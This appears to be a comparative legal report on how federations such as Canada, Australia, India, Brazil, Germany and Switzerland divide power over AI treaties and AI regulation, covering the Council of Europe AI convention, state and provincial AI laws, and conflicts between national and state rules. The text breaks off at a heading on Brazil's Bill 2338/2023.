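Under Article 54 of the Swiss constitution, the national government (the Confederation) conducts foreign relations and can make treaties even on cantonal subjects. Article 55 requires it to consult the cantons, whose views carry particular weight when a treaty affects their powers. Article 56 allows cantons to make their own treaties on cantonal subjects. The cantons usually implement the parts of a national treaty that fall within their responsibilities, and a national statute requires them to adapt their laws in good time. It is less settled whether the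 Confederation could legislate for a canton that refused.

In Germany, the national government and the Länder have never agreed on whether the Basic Law lets the national government make treaties on subjects that belong exclusively to the Länder. In 1957 they set the dispute aside in the Lindau Agreement. The national government negotiates such treaties but gets the Länder's consent before they become binding, and the Länder then pass the necessary laws. Earlier that year the Federal Constitutional Court had refused to make Lower Saxony follow a 1933 treaty with the Vatican in its school law, so the national government had good reason to want consent in advance.

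Belgium gives its constituent units the most control over treaties. Its regions and language communities make their own treaties on subjects they govern. A treaty that covers both national and regional subjects is called a mixed treaty, and Belgium can ratify it only after every parliament concerned has approved it. In October 2016 the region of Wallonia held up Belgium's signature of the EU's trade agreement with Canada for about two weeks.

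### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each country to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a country can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. Stoyanova traces this treatment of public and private users to the setting in which countries negotiated the treaty, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

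Countries must also have a system for assessing and reducing risks, and independent bodies to oversee compliance. They must consider whether to ban uses of AI they regard as incompatible with human rights. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have a remedy, with enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain.

The treaty would give little support to a national law on testing frontier models. It calls for tests before first use only "where appropriate", and it excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) also allows countries to comply through existing laws, and even administrative measures. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to join, but would also make it a weaker basis for a demanding national law in Australia.

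Article 33, the federal clause, allows a federation to limit its obligations to what its division of powers permits, "provided that this Convention shall apply to the central government". On subjects that belong to constituent units, the national government must send them the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. The Council of Europe explains that the clause was meant to let as many countries as possible join, and that some national governments cannot order their constituent units to adopt the measures the treaty requires.

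The federal clause in the Council of Europe's AI treaty suits Canada well. It suits Switzerland less, because Swiss cantons have a duty to adapt their laws, and the clause lets a national government do no more than encourage its constituent units only where they are "not obliged by the constitutional system of the federation to take legislative measures". Australia would have trouble relying on the clause at all. Tasmania cited a similar clause in the World Heritage Convention in 1983, but it did not help the state once the High Court had found that the national parliament had the power to act.

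Canada may have another way to join. Article 32 lets a country name the territories to which the treaty will apply, and Canada has used similar provisions to bring in provinces one by one. The Hague convention on child abduction, for example, covered only four provinces when Canada joined it in 1983. According to the explanatory report, a country should not leave out part of its territory without a valid reason, such as different legal systems.

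By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member countries. No federation had invoked the federal clause, though Canada and Switzerland can still do so when they ratify.

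| Federation | What a treaty adds to national lawmaking power | Framework Convention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Nothing | Signed February 2025, not ratified |
| Australia | Power to carry out genuine and specific obligations | Helped negotiate, not signed |
| India | Power to implement any treaty or conference decision | Not a negotiator; could join only by invitation once the treaty is in force |
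| Brazil | A treaty can override limits on ordinary national law | Same position as India |
| Switzerland | Power to bind the cantons, which carry out their own share | Signed March 2025, not ratified |
| Germany | Nothing on exclusive Länder subjects | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Belgium | Nothing on regional subjects | Covered by the EU's ratification |

Germany and Belgium did not sign the treaty themselves. An agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member countries, so the German Länder and Wallonia did not get the say they would have had if their national governments had signed. The EU has declared that it will implement the treaty for private companies through the AI Act.

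### Switzerland's implementing bill

Switzerland does not yet have a bill. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty, and the justice ministry had until the end of 2026 to complete its work, according to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026). On 28 October 2026 the government published a progress report instead. It now plans to put the binding measures out for public consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The general rules will cover only matters close to fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and discrimination, and other changes will be made sector by sector. After the consultation, the government still has to write a final bill and get it through parliament, and voters could then demand a referendum, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

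The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), preparatory material for a workshop, shows why new law is necessary. Private companies and national bodies must already assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data. But the justice office concluded that this duty does not meet the treaty's requirements, because an AI system can do harm without using personal data and the assessment does not necessarily cover rights such as protection from discrimination.

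The cantons' share of the work is harder to estimate because the national government's main legal study, BAKOM's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*, does not examine cantonal or local law. This omission matters because the treaty's strictest duties fall on public authorities, and the cantons run much of the public sector. Some cantons have begun their own assessments, and a paper from Kanton Zug has a chapter on the canton's need for AI rules.

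### A patient in an Ontario hospital

Suppose a public hospital in Ontario uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software relies on how patients describe their symptoms aloud, and it regularly ranks deaf patients too low. One of them waits nine hours with a burst appendix. Article 14 of the treaty would entitle her to enough information to contest the decision and to an effective way to complain.

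Ratifying the treaty would not let Canada's Parliament pass a law giving the patient the protections in Article 14, because hospitals are a provincial subject. If Canada had used the federal clause, the national government would only have to send Article 14 to Ontario and recommend it. Without the clause, Canada would be in breach of the treaty if Ontario did nothing, but the patient still could not use the treaty to make the hospital answer her. The national government could offer Ontario money on condition that its hospitals comply. Pelletier thinks the national government might one day use its spending power this way to support its work on AI.

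She would have some remedies anyway. Ontario's human rights law bans discrimination in services and lets her take a complaint to a tribunal. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also binds the provinces, and in *Eldridge* (1997) the Supreme Court held that British Columbia had violated deaf patients' right to equality by not providing sign language interpreters for their medical care. But she may lack proof. She may never learn why she waited unless the hospital has to keep records of how the software ranks people and tell patients that it uses such software. Ontario could impose those duties under its 2024 public-sector statute, once it makes the necessary regulations.

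If the hospital were in Sydney and Australia had ratified the treaty, the national parliament could probably impose the duties itself. The state of New South Wales might argue that Article 14 is too weak to support a law, since it requires remedies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations require them and its legal system allows them. That argument has some merit, but the World Heritage Convention was also heavily qualified, and four judges still found that it imposed an obligation. Meanwhile, the patient could complain under Australia's national disability discrimination law, which already covers state hospitals.

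If India had joined the treaty, Article 253 of its constitution would allow a national law covering state hospitals. In Switzerland, a cantonal hospital in Zurich would have to follow the canton's own rules for meeting the country's treaty obligations, and a patient in a neighbouring canton might have to follow a different procedure. A patient in a German hospital would look first to EU law, because the AI Act classes emergency triage software as high-risk, although the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

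## Which AI uses states and provinces can regulate, and what they have done

Ontario could require a hospital to keep records of how its triage software ranks patients, because Canadian provinces have authority over hospitals. How far other states and provinces can regulate AI use depends on which subjects their constitutions leave to them.

The table shows which level of government mainly makes the law or runs the service for the subjects that matter most to AI. "Shared" means both levels have a substantial role.

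| Subject | Canada | Australia | India | Brazil | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and consumers | Provinces | Joint consumer law | Shared | National for contracts, shared for consumers | National | National |
| Employment | Provinces for most jobs | National for most private jobs, states for workplace safety | Shared | National | National | National |
| Hospitals | Provinces | States | States | Shared | Shared | Cantons |
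| Schools | Provinces | States | Shared | Shared | Länder | Cantons |
| Police | Provinces | States | States | States | Länder | Cantons |
| Professional licences | Provinces | States, often through joint schemes | Shared | National | National for doctors and lawyers | National standards, cantonal licences |
| Land use | Provinces | States | States | Municipalities, under national rules | Municipalities, under national and Länder rules | Cantons, under national principles |
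| Electricity | Provinces | States, through joint rules | Shared | National | National | Shared |

Canadian provinces have the widest powers to regulate AI uses. Their laws on contracts and careless statements can apply even to AI in industries that Parliament regulates, such as aviation. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had flown. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, but in 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about $800, without needing an AI statute to do so. A German Land or a Swiss canton could not change the law that governs such a claim, because civil law is national in both countries.

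In health care, different authorities usually regulate the sale of an AI product and its use. A national regulator (or in Germany, EU law) determines whether a company may sell software that reads X-rays, while whoever runs the hospital decides whether a radiologist has to check each result. Authority over schools is simpler in Canada, Australia, Germany and Switzerland, where the province, state or canton alone can decide whether software may mark an exam.

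Licensing bodies regulate professionals rather than the software they use. A Canadian law society can discipline a lawyer who files a court document citing cases that a chatbot invented, but it has little authority over the company that made the chatbot.

States, provinces and cantons run most policing in all six federations, so they decide whether their officers use facial recognition. They have less say over how the resulting evidence is used, because criminal procedure is national in Canada, Brazil, Germany and Switzerland, and in India both levels of government can legislate on it. Only the Australian states write most of their own criminal law.

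States and provinces also have some control over the building of AI through their power over land and electricity. Since 2023, Quebec's government has had to approve any new electricity connection of five megawatts or more, a small amount for a data centre. A province can reject a project this way, but the company can then train the same model somewhere else.

### Ontario's job advertisements

Outside privacy law, few states or provinces have imposed AI-specific duties on private companies. Ontario's legislature did so in 2024 by amending its employment standards statute, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers that use AI to "screen, assess or select" applicants for a publicly advertised job must disclose this in the advertisement, according to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*.

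The duty falls on the employer, even when a recruitment firm does the screening. A company that builds CV-scoring software has no duty under this rule unless it is hiring for itself. The employer can comply with one sentence and does not have to describe the system or explain how it is used.

Employers with fewer than 25 employees are exempt, as are the provincial government and its agencies. The rule also does not cover jobs performed entirely outside Ontario, or banks and airlines, which fall under national labour law.

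The Government of Ontario's *Rules and Exemptions re Job Postings* (2024) defines AI broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI in hiring*, three lawyers from the firm Osler pointed out that even basic office software now contains AI, and that many employers put a blanket statement about AI in every advertisement. Such a statement protects the employer but tells applicants very little.

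An employer that breaks the rule can face a compliance order, a monetary penalty or prosecution. A court can fine a corporation up to $100,000 for a first conviction and up to $500,000 for a third. The Osler lawyers doubted that regulators would enforce aggressively at first where no wages are at stake.

Employers have responded anyway. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of Ontario job advertisements mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. In the rest of Canada, it rose from 4% to 12%, partly because large retailers began using the same wording in other provinces. The average across nine other advanced economies was 7% in May.

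Indeed's tracker searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so its figures also include advertisements for jobs that require AI skills. But the jump is too sudden and widespread for demand for those skills to explain most of it. Mentions of AI rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks, including retail and home care. Indeed thinks the use of AI in hiring is probably higher than 28%, because small employers are exempt and some larger ones have not complied.

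Whether the rule has helped applicants is less clear. Outside the technology sector, advertisements that mention AI attract about as many applications per day as those that do not. Applicants may not mind the use of AI, may not have noticed the mention of it, or may have no better option. When the bill was before the legislature, the Ontario Human Rights Commission called the proposal "a positive first step" towards transparency and safety. But the rule does not require an employer to test its software for bias or tell a rejected applicant what score she received. If the software discriminates against her, she has to rely on the province's older human rights law, and the advertisement gives her only a reason to ask questions.

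### Digital work systems in New South Wales

New South Wales regulates AI at work as a safety hazard, which suits Australia's division of power. Since *Work Choices*, most labour law for company employees has been national, but the current national statute leaves workplace safety to the states. A state therefore has a stronger legal basis for regulating software that assigns shifts or delivery targets if it treats the software as a danger to health.

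Both houses of the New South Wales parliament approved the bill's final text on 12 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. The bill received assent on 18 February, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a page by SafeWork NSW, the state workplace safety regulator that will enforce the Act.

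The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". That covers a warehouse program that sets picking targets, and probably a spreadsheet formula that assigns shifts. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system does not endanger workers' health and safety when it allocates work. The text that the lower house sent to the upper house, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), listed four risks a business must consider: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination.

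The Act also expands unions' power to inspect work systems. Union officials with a safety permit could already inspect a system if they suspected a breach of safety law. Under the Act, they can also require the business to help them, which matters when the system requires a login and only a few employees understand it. Opposition parties secured changes to the bill's timing and to some of its rights and duties, according to Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. The final Act requires officials to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, which the lower house's text did not.

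Most of the Act is not yet in force, so nobody can yet know whether it works. The regulator must first publish guidelines on the union power, and the remaining provisions cannot start until at least a month after that. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* shows that three rounds of consultation were still planned in mid-2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a start date since. Workers have some protection in the meantime, because the regulator regards part of the new law as clarifying the duty of care that businesses already owe them.

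Once the duties start, a business that breaches them can be prosecuted under the state's general safety law. The law firm Holding Redlich expects the regulator to begin with education and to use improvement notices, which order a business to fix a problem. The regulator has promised about 20 specialist inspectors for psychological hazards at work, and their job will include digital systems.

Other states may eventually follow. Safe Work Australia, a national body, drafts model safety laws that apply in a state only if its parliament adopts them. If the model laws come to cover digital work systems, the New South Wales minister must review the state's own provisions and consider which version protects workers better. A national review published in October 2026 called for a strategy on AI at work, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep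 up with new workplace risks* (2026). Getting from a strategy to a model law would take much more work, so New South Wales may be the only state with such provisions for a while.

### Goiás and the shared power over science

Brazilian states have less authority to regulate AI, but Goiás passed Complementary Law 205 in May 2025. Most of the law promotes AI. It offers tax and credit incentives for data centres, encourages them to run on biomethane, and brings AI lessons into state schools. It also creates sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision. A company testing an autonomous agent in a sandbox must limit what the agent can do, keep a human supervising it, and get users' informed consent.

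The law also gives people some rights against those who use AI to make decisions about them, which the state's attorney general describes in Oliveira (2025), *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205*. People have a right to know that they are dealing with an automated system and what it is for. If a decision significantly affects them, they can ask for the facts behind it to contest it, subject to trade secret protection. The law bans discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender or sexual orientation, but does not treat risk analysis based on sound statistics as unlawful discrimination.

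Some of the rights do not apply when a human makes the final decision. This exception could remove much of the protection, since a lender might avoid those rights by having an employee click to approve each of the software's recommendations. Oliveira's summary mentions no fines, and the ethics body the law creates is only advisory. The state will not formally evaluate the law until it has been in force for four years.

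Oliveira defends the state's power to pass the law mainly by citing Article 24 of the national constitution, which gives the states shared power over science, technology, research and innovation, as well as education, consumer protection and the environment. He argues that Goiás filled in details on these subjects and left civil liability for AI to the national Congress. He adds that the Supreme Federal Court presumes a state law valid where no national law conflicts with it or fully covers the subject.

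Article 22 reserves computing to the national level, but Leonardo David Quintiliano, in a chapter of Pinto and Peixoto's *Governo Digital, Direito e Novas Tecnologias II* (2026), reads "computing" as the technical organisation of automated processing. He argues that a court should identify a rule's field and purpose before deciding which level of government has the power to make it. A rule about the effects of automated decisions on consumers would then fall under consumer protection.

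This is a sensible reading, but Quintiliano concedes that the Supreme Federal Court has been stricter with the states. In 2020 it struck down a São Paulo law for intruding on the national power over telecommunications, although the state had defended the law as a health measure. The Goiás provisions on schools, research and incentives look safe, but those on private companies' automated decisions are more likely to be struck down, particularly since a 2022 amendment gave the national government exclusive power over personal data. Oliveira also claims that a future national AI law would leave the Goiás law fully valid, but he can't be sure of that until Congress settles the text.

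### Tamil Nadu's policy and police facial recognition

Indian states have broad powers over AI but have used them mostly to write policies. Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy on safe and ethical AI asks departments to score an AI system on qualities such as fairness, privacy and protection against misuse before releasing it to the public. The policy carries no fine, and a citizen would struggle to enforce it in court. Karnataka has gone further with a 2025 statute on gig workers, which requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems affect their pay and conditions.

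Police in Tamil Nadu, Telangana and several other Indian states use facial recognition. A state legislature could set rules on whom officers may scan and how long they may keep the images, but no state appears to have passed a statute specifically on facial recognition. A 2022 national law lets police take and store photographs of people they arrest, but it was not written to cover scanning crowds.

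S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, has asked the Telangana High Court to stop the state's police from using facial recognition. In 2021, during the pandemic, police stopped him in the street, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. His case relies on a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that the government may limit privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. Masood argues that no law authorises police facial recognition. In January 2022 the High Court called on the state to respond, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. If Masood wins, Telangana could still pass a statute to permit the technology, but it would have to defend the limits it chose.

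### A study of 183 proposals in Brazil

Brazilian states also run their own police, and their legislators' AI proposals concern public security more than any other subject. The Iniciativa Direito à Memória e Justiça Racial, a campaign group against state violence, found 183 AI proposals from 2023 to 2025 in the legislatures of Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Espírito Santo, Paraná and Santa Catarina. Public security accounted for 48% of them (about 88) and education for 22%. No other subject, including work and consumer protection, reached 10%. The national news agency reported these figures in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* (Bocchini, 2026).

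The security proposals mostly concern cameras, drones, facial recognition and monitoring centres, and some would set up funds to pay for them. A proposal to buy facial recognition for the police promotes the use of AI rather than restricting it, so the number of AI proposals is a poor measure of how strictly the states regulate AI.

IDMJR analyses public security in terms of structural racism, and a project description from Fundo Brasil, a human rights foundation, lists cutting spending on police and prisons among its aims. The group also decided which proposals counted as public security. Brasil de Fato reports that for an earlier study of Rio, the group read the official gazette daily and the legislature's agenda weekly. This is a reasonable way to find proposals, and other researchers could check the count against the same public records. They might dispute some of the categories, but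 reclassifying a few borderline cases would not close the gap between 48% and 22%.

The five states hold about two-fifths of Brazil's population. They are all in the south and southeast, so Goiás is not among them. The figures also cover proposals, many of which will never become law. Brazil's pending national bill would regulate biometric systems in public security, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), so Congress could still limit how state police use equipment they have already bought.

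### Challenges in court

No court in the six federations appears to have struck down a state or provincial AI law for exceeding that government's powers. Ontario's rule is less than a year old, and most of the New South Wales Act has not yet taken effect. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has fought Canadian provinces in court, but those cases concern their privacy laws.

The most important ruling so far came from Germany and concerned rights. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let police use software to search and combine data from many databases. Hesse's police used a system from the American company Palantir. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws violated people's right to control their personal information, because they allowed far-reaching analyses without a sufficiently concrete danger. The judges warned that self-learning systems could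 make the intrusion worse. The states kept their power over policing, and Hesse continued to use the software after rewriting its law.

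## What happens when national and state rules conflict

A valid national law usually prevails over a state or provincial law on the same point, even if the state or province acted within its own powers. Federations differ in what they count as a conflict. Canadian courts set a provincial law aside only if nobody could obey both laws or if the provincial law defeats the national law's purpose. German courts can set a state law aside once the national parliament has fully dealt with the subject, even if the two laws agree.

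In a hypothetical federation, a national law requires chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to reduce harm to minors, such as filtering sexual content and directing suicidal teenagers to sources of help. (Canada's Bill C-34 contains similar duties.) One state bans companies from offering companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting friendship or romance, to anyone under 16. A company can obey both laws by refusing accounts to under-16s in that state and following the national duty for everyone else. Because it is possible to comply with both laws, the ban can't fail on the ground that compliance is impossible. Whether it survives depends on each country's other tests for conflict.

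### Canada

In Canada, the priority of national law is called paramountcy. A judge first checks that each law is valid on its own. If both are, the provincial law stops operating to the extent that a person cannot comply with both laws or that it frustrates the purpose of the national law. The provincial law takes effect again if Parliament repeals the national one. Whoever claims a conflict has to prove it.

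The closest precedent is a Canadian dispute over cigarette displays. Saskatchewan banned shops from displaying tobacco anywhere that under-18s could enter, although the national Tobacco Act allowed shops to display it. A manufacturer argued that the province had taken away a right Parliament had granted, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in 2005. The court found that a shopkeeper could obey both laws by hiding the packets or keeping minors out, and that the provincial ban served Parliament's own aim of protecting young people's health.

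The chatbot ban would probably survive for the same reasons. The company's best argument would be that Parliament wanted teenagers to have access to safe chatbots, which it could support, for instance, if the statute listed such access among its purposes. A similar argument succeeded in 1990, when the Supreme Court held that Saskatchewan could not make a bank give notice before seizing a farmer's machinery, because Parliament had given banks an immediate right to seize it.

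A company could also argue, though weakly, that a consumer protection law cannot cover online services because only Parliament can regulate them. Brideau and Brosseau note that provincial consumer laws can apply even to broadcasting, an exclusive national subject. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children under 13, including on television.

### Australia

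Section 109 of Australia's constitution makes a state law invalid to the extent that it is inconsistent with a national law. The High Court finds an inconsistency in any of three situations:

1. Nobody could obey both laws.
2. The state law takes away or weakens a right that the national law gives. In 1926 a New South Wales statute set a 44-hour working week, while a national award set 48 hours. An employer could have obeyed both by asking for only 44 hours, but the state law still failed because it cut into the employer's rights under the award.
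3. The national parliament meant its law to be the only one on the subject, which lawyers call covering the field. A state law in that field then fails even if its rules are identical.

In 1983 Australia's High Court held that the national Racial Discrimination Act was meant to be the complete law on the subject, so New South Wales's own ban on racial discrimination was invalid. Parliament quickly added a clause saying that the Act was not intended, and had never been intended, to exclude state laws that could operate alongside it. The next year the court ruled four to three that the clause applied only from when it was added, because Parliament could not retrospectively revive a state law that the constitution had already made invalid. A student who had won damages from the University of Wollongong under the state law therefore lost his award.

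Clauses that preserve state law are now common in national statutes. If a national chatbot law contained one, a state ban on offering chatbots to teenagers would probably survive. The clause would not protect the ban if the national law also gave companies that met its standard a right to serve teenagers, because the ban would take away that right. Without a preservation clause, a court would look at how complete the national law was. A short general duty leaves room for state rules, but a statute with its own regulator and detailed codes for each age group probably does not.

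### India

The outcome in India depends partly on which of the constitution's three lists supports each law. The shared list includes "infants and minors", so a state could base its ban on that entry. If the Union law also relied on the shared list, it would prevail under Article 254, and any conflicting part of the state law would be void. To decide whether the laws conflict, judges look for a direct contradiction or for signs that the Union parliament meant to write a complete code. A stricter state ban has a fair chance of surviving alongside a Union law that contains only a general duty.

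A state can also protect its law in advance under Article 254(2). The governor sends the state's bill to the President of India, and if the President assents, the law prevails within that state. The President acts on the advice of the Union cabinet, so the state needs permission from the government whose law it wants to depart from.

In 2014, India's Supreme Court stopped *jallikattu*, a bull-taming sport in Tamil Nadu, under the national law on cruelty to animals. In 2017, with the President's assent, the state amended that law within its own territory to allow the sport, and the Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 2023. The Union parliament can still amend or repeal a state law that has received assent.

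The President's assent would not help the state if the Union based its chatbot law on an exclusive power, such as its power over communications, because Article 254(2) covers only conflicts on shared subjects. It would have to persuade a court that its ban was mainly about children or public health and affected communications only incidentally.

In June 2025 the Madras High Court upheld Tamil Nadu's limits on online games played for money, which exclude under-18s and stop all play between midnight and 5 am. The court rejected the gaming companies' argument that national IT rules already covered the subject. In August India's parliament passed a national ban on such games, which leaves the state's limits little to regulate.

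### Germany and Switzerland

Article 31 of Germany's Basic Law states that national law overrides state law (*Bundesrecht bricht Landesrecht*). Courts seldom need it, because Article 72 usually resolves the conflict first. On concurrent subjects, the states may legislate only as long as, and to the extent that, the national parliament has not done so. Once parliament has regulated a matter conclusively, the states have no power to add to its rules.

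In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that capped the rents of about 1.5 million flats in Berlin, which is both a city and a Land (state). The national civil code already limited rents, though less strictly, and the court held that it left no room for state rules. Berlin's law was therefore void from the start, and many tenants had to pay their landlords the difference between the capped rent and the rent in their contracts.

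A national chatbot law would probably block the Land's ban in the same way. Article 72 lets the Länder deviate from national law on a few subjects, but the protection of minors is not one of them. A Land's best chance would be to classify its ban as media law, which the Basic Law leaves to the Länder. All sixteen Länder already have a joint treaty that protects minors from harmful online content. But a court might decide that a chatbot is a consumer service rather than a medium, because it composes its text for a single user.

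Switzerland gives its cantons more room to legislate. Article 49 of its constitution gives national law priority over contrary cantonal law, but the Federal Supreme Court lets a canton legislate in a field that national law covers if the canton has a different purpose and does not undermine the national rules. Labour law is national, but in 2017 the court upheld Neuchâtel's minimum wage on this basis because the canton's aim was to fight poverty. A cantonal chatbot ban would be easy to defend if the national law covered only data protection. If the national law also protected minors, the canton would have to show that the national parliament had left room for stricter rules.

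### The EU AI Act's limit on stricter rules

In Germany, both the national duty and the Land's ban must also comply with EU law. The AI Act's preamble says that member countries may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. The Act therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum level of regulation on the matters it covers.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a seriously harmful way, but it does not ban companion chatbots for everyone under 16. If a Land imposed such a ban, a company could argue that the Land had added a restriction the EU chose not to impose. The Land could reply that it was setting an age limit, as governments do for alcohol and gambling, and that the AI Act leaves consumer protection law in place.

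The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided such a case. The company's argument seems stronger, because the ban singles out one kind of AI system. Many American providers also have their European base in Ireland, and in 2023 the court held that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms established in another member country.

One explicit exception to the Act's limit lets member countries keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that favour workers more than the Act does. Germany could therefore ban employers from scoring warehouse staff with AI, even though the Act would allow it with safeguards. A Land could hardly do the same for private employees, because national labour law already covers them, but it could protect its own civil servants. The Act also permits stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition by Länder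 police in public places.

### Brazil's general rules

Article 24 of Brazil's constitution lists the protection of children among the subjects on which both Congress and the states may legislate, so a state could ban companion chatbots for under-16s as a supplement to Congress's general rules. If Congress has passed no general rules, a state may legislate fully to meet its own needs. If Congress later passes them, they suspend the state law wherever the two conflict. The suspended part is not repealed, so it can take effect again if the national rules no longer apply.

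Brazil's constitution does not define "general rules". *A aplicação da presumption against preemption pelo Supremo Tribunal Federal (2016-2025)* (Nascimento and Silva, 2026) attributes many of the disputes that reach the Supreme Federal Court to this gap. Congress often passes detailed statutes and calls them general, leaving the states almost nothing to add.

The state would argue that its chatbot ban supplements the national duty by protecting children more strictly. The company would answer that Congress had allowed teenagers to use safe chatbots, so the ban contradicts the national rule. The company could also argue that Article 24 doesn't apply because the ban is really about computing or telecommunications, which Article 22 reserves to Congress. If the court agreed, the ban would fail even if Congress had passed no law on chatbots.

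### A presumption in favour of state law

Some Brazilian judges and scholars want courts to presume that a state law is valid. Under this approach, a national law displaces a state law only if Congress has clearly said so or has regulated the matter exhaustively. They borrow the idea from the United States, where it is called the presumption against preemption.

In 2016, Justice Edson Fachin introduced to Brazil's Supreme Federal Court the idea that states can decide a question that national law does not clearly settle. The cases concerned state laws that required phone companies to block mobile signals in prisons, and he reasoned that no national law clearly settled who had to install the blockers. The majority classified the state laws as telecommunications rules and struck them down.

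Nascimento and Silva searched the court's database for the English phrase and examined 39 rulings from 2016 to 2025. The state or municipal law survived in 12 and failed in 27. Laws on health, consumer protection and the environment survived most often, while laws on telecommunications, electricity, transport and labour usually failed. The figures do not show how much the presumption helped, because in some rulings only a dissenting judge relied on it, and the study did not compare these rulings with cases in which nobody mentioned it.

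In 2017 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld state bans on asbestos, although it had rejected such bans in 2003. By 2017 scientists knew more about the dangers, and the court held that the national law permitting some asbestos was unconstitutional. That left no valid national rule, so the states had full power to legislate. In 2020 the court upheld a state law on labelling genetically modified food because it protected consumers more strictly than the national rules did.

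Other rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2018 the court let a state require health insurers to explain in writing why they had refused to cover a treatment. In 2019 it struck down a Rio de Janeiro law that made insurers notify customers by registered letter when a hospital or doctor left their network. Nascimento and Silva conclude that the court applies the presumption selectively and rarely explains when a national law is exhaustive.

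Supporters of the presumption argue that it makes Congress state its intentions openly and keeps decisions close to the voters. It works best if the national legislature corrects courts that misread its intentions, but a 2007 study in the *Harvard Law Review*, which the two scholars cite, found that the US Congress had rarely responded to the Supreme Court's preemption rulings between 1983 and 2003. A presumption could therefore leave a state law in force for years after the national legislature stopped wanting it.

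How the court classifies the chatbot ban would probably matter more than the presumption. During the pandemic, several states cut private school fees and defended the cuts as education and consumer policy. The court treated them as civil law, which is a national responsibility, and struck them down. A ban presented as protection for children's health would be more likely to survive than one full of technical requirements for software.

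### When there is no national law

| Federation | State ban alongside the national duty | State ban with no national law | Effect of a later, conflicting national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Probably survives | Stands | Ban stops operating where the two conflict |
| Australia | Survives if the national law preserves state law and gives no right to serve minors | Stands | Ban is invalid where the two conflict |
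| India | Has a fair chance; safer with the President's assent if both laws use the shared list | Stands if it is mainly about children or public health | Ban is void where the two conflict, and Parliament can override one that has assent |
| Brazil | Uncertain | Stands under Article 24, fails under Article 22 | Ban is suspended where the two conflict |
| Germany | Probably fails | Stands under German law, doubtful under EU law | Ban loses force once the national rules are conclusive |
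| Switzerland | Survives if it has a different purpose or the national law leaves room | Stands | Ban gives way where the two conflict |

A state can pass a law without the national parliament acting first or giving permission, because the state's power comes from the constitution. Canada's decision to do without a general AI law therefore does not displace any law in Ontario or Quebec. A cabinet's policy of leaving companies alone is not a statute, so it cannot conflict with a provincial statute.

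This reasoning does not apply to subjects reserved for the national government. If only Brazil's Congress can legislate on computing, a state cannot fill the gap just because Congress is slow. It can legislate only on specific points that Congress has authorised the states to cover.

A national law can also block state rules on matters it deliberately leaves unregulated. In Germany, a deliberate omission from an otherwise complete federal law can prevent the Länder from filling the gap. In Australia, the national parliament can regulate part of a field and intend the rest to stay free of regulation. A national AI law that imposed duties only on high-risk systems might therefore prevent a state from regulating low-risk ones. Whether it did would depend on what the national parliament intended, so there is good reason to state that intention in the law.

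A later national AI law would not automatically override existing state or provincial laws. In Canada, Ontario's rule on job advertisements would probably survive a national duty to test hiring software, since an employer can easily both test the software and disclose its use. In Australia, the New South Wales duties on digital work systems would be at risk if a national law covered the same field without preserving state safety law.

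### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

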